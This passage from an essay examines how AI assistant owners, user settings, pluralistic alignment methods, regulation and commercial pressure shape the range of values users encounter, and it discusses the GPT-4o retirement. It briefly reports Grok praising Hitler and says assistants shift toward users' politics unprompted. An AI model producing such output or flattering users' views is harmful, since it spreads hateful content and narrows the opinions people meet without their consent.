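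Owners can also change what their customers want. *Media Slant is Contagious* (Widmer, Abed Meraim and colleagues, 2025) found that local newspapers moved to the right in places where more people watched Fox News. The change took several years and seems to have come mainly from a shift in local political opinion. If assistants had a similar effect, an owner could later say it was only giving users what they asked for. Hidden slant had a small effect in the chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues, which makes this less likely, but that experiment lasted only weeks.

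### What users can change inside one assistant

Unlike a newspaper, which usually prints one edition for a whole town, an assistant can give each reader a different answer. But the settings that are easiest to find have little to do with values. ChatGPT users can adjust its warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and use of emoji, which OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes as adjusting "the vibe" while keeping the same capabilities. They can also pick a personality, with options that include Professional, Friendly, Nerdy and Cynical, according to Tom's Guide's *I changed ChatGPT's personality and it's 10x more useful now*. The Cynical and Friendly personalities may sound different but still give the same account of a war.

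Custom instructions go further because they can change the advice as well as the tone. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) explains that they tell ChatGPT what to know about the user and how to respond in new conversations. For example, a user could write that they are an observant Muslim and want financial advice that avoids interest.

OpenAI publishes rules that determine how far such instructions can go. Its *Model Spec* (2025) separates fixed, root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a user can ask for a humorous insult, although the model would normally avoid abuse, but can't get help making a bomb. Most root-level rules are prohibitions like this one.

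Much of what people argue about is adjustable. In an early 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, users could override the instruction to take an objective point of view, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The spec also told the model to present perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion when asked. One of its fixed rules banned helping with targeted political manipulation. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude similarly sets a few absolute limits and many defaults that businesses and users can adjust.

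The rules usually allow someone to choose profile B, but a model may not follow them consistently, and strong default stances can be hard to change. The company also decides which rules are fixed and can change whether a subject is fixed or adjustable. Publishing the rules at least lets outsiders notice such changes.

### Building several outlooks into one model

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make one AI system serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds. An Overton-pluralistic model includes all the reasonable views in its reply. A steerable model adopts the view the user asks for. A distributional model gives each view in proportion to how common it is in a given population.

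These methods would lead to very different experiences. Suppose people ask whether assisted dying is wrong, and their views divide 70, 20 and 10. A distributional model gives the first answer 70 percent of the time, whoever is asking, so the chance that a person gets their own view is

0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54.

A steerable model gives nearly everyone their own view if they state it. The overall mix of answers is the same, and so is D, at 0.46. An Overton-pluralistic model gives everyone the same reply, which contains three views. D is 0 in this case because it measures differences between the replies users get, not variety within a reply.

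For a contested question, an Overton-pluralistic answer may do more for public debate than three assistants that each confirm what their users think. But somebody, normally the developer, has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. A steerable model gives users more control, but the developer still chooses the default and the limits. Sorensen and colleagues also presented evidence that standard training on preferred answers may leave a model with a narrower range of answers than people give. A company that wants a steerable assistant may therefore have to train for it.

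### Whether people use the settings

Most people probably keep an assistant's default values. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said fewer than 1 percent of free users had been using its slower reasoning models on a given day. The figure rose to 7 percent after ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically. Switching models is easier than describing one's values in writing, and it can bring an obvious improvement. Many people also wouldn't know which instruction to write, because they haven't seen how the assistant would answer with a different one.

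Assistants can also adapt without instruction, by using memory or, as in the Brazilian study, by shifting toward the user's politics. Two people with opposite politics may therefore get different answers from the same assistant, which raises D. But each encounters fewer opinions they disagree with, and neither chose this. The same company still decides for both how far the assistant should agree with people.

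### Pressures on distributors

Laws like China's make assistants more alike within a country and less alike between countries. In the United States, a July 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order covers only government purchases, but a company may prefer to train one model that satisfies every customer. The government's definition of neutrality could then influence the default that everybody gets.

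Companies also have a reputational reason to choose a cautious default. If one company offered both a devout assistant and a radical one, critics could hold it responsible for the worst answers of both. Even xAI apologized after Grok praised Hitler. App stores' content rules give companies another reason to be cautious.

Advertisers tend to avoid controversy, but they may have less influence on assistants than on television. When OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, it said it would keep them away from sensitive subjects such as politics and health. That separation gives advertisers less reason to worry about what the assistant says about abortion. They could still object to the assistant as a whole, as many did to X after Musk bought it.

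Demand for variety works against these pressures. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that people prefer newspapers that share their politics, and roleplayers on OpenRouter seem to like models with fewer filters. Variety is also cheaper for an AI company than for Sinclair, which has to pay news reporters in each city.

A large company can satisfy both sides by making the default bland and letting users ask for something else. OpenAI's rules broadly take this approach. The compromise makes commercial sense and can work well for people who know what they want. But if few people change the default, most users will still encounter much the same values.

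### Who can take the choice away

A company that offers a choice of models in its product can take that choice away, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users who had become attached to GPT-4o's warmer manner protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. In February 2026 the company removed it again, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That was still hundreds of thousands of people, and they couldn't move GPT-4o to another service because OpenAI had never published its weights.

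The company had ordinary reasons to retire an old model that few people used. An owner can also remove variety because it dislikes an opinion. ThePrint reports that CNews dropped the commentator Philippe Bilger in January 2026, after he criticized Israel's conduct in Gaza and defended the judges who had convicted former president Nicolas Sarkozy. Bilger said he agreed with 90 percent of what he heard on the channel but had realized that it accepted "only one" line of thought.

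Users have more control over instructions they wrote than over a company's presets, since they can paste them into a rival assistant. They have the most control over an open model on their own computer, because nobody can withdraw it. Someone who uses an open model through an app depends on the app's owner, but if the owner drops the model, another company can offer the same one.

Even people who never switch may benefit from being able to. In the invented market, a newcomer that needs 13 percent of users can offer profile B if the large company drops it. If reaching users becomes so expensive that a newcomer needs 25 percent, the large company can drop B without attracting a competitor, however good and cheap the open models are.
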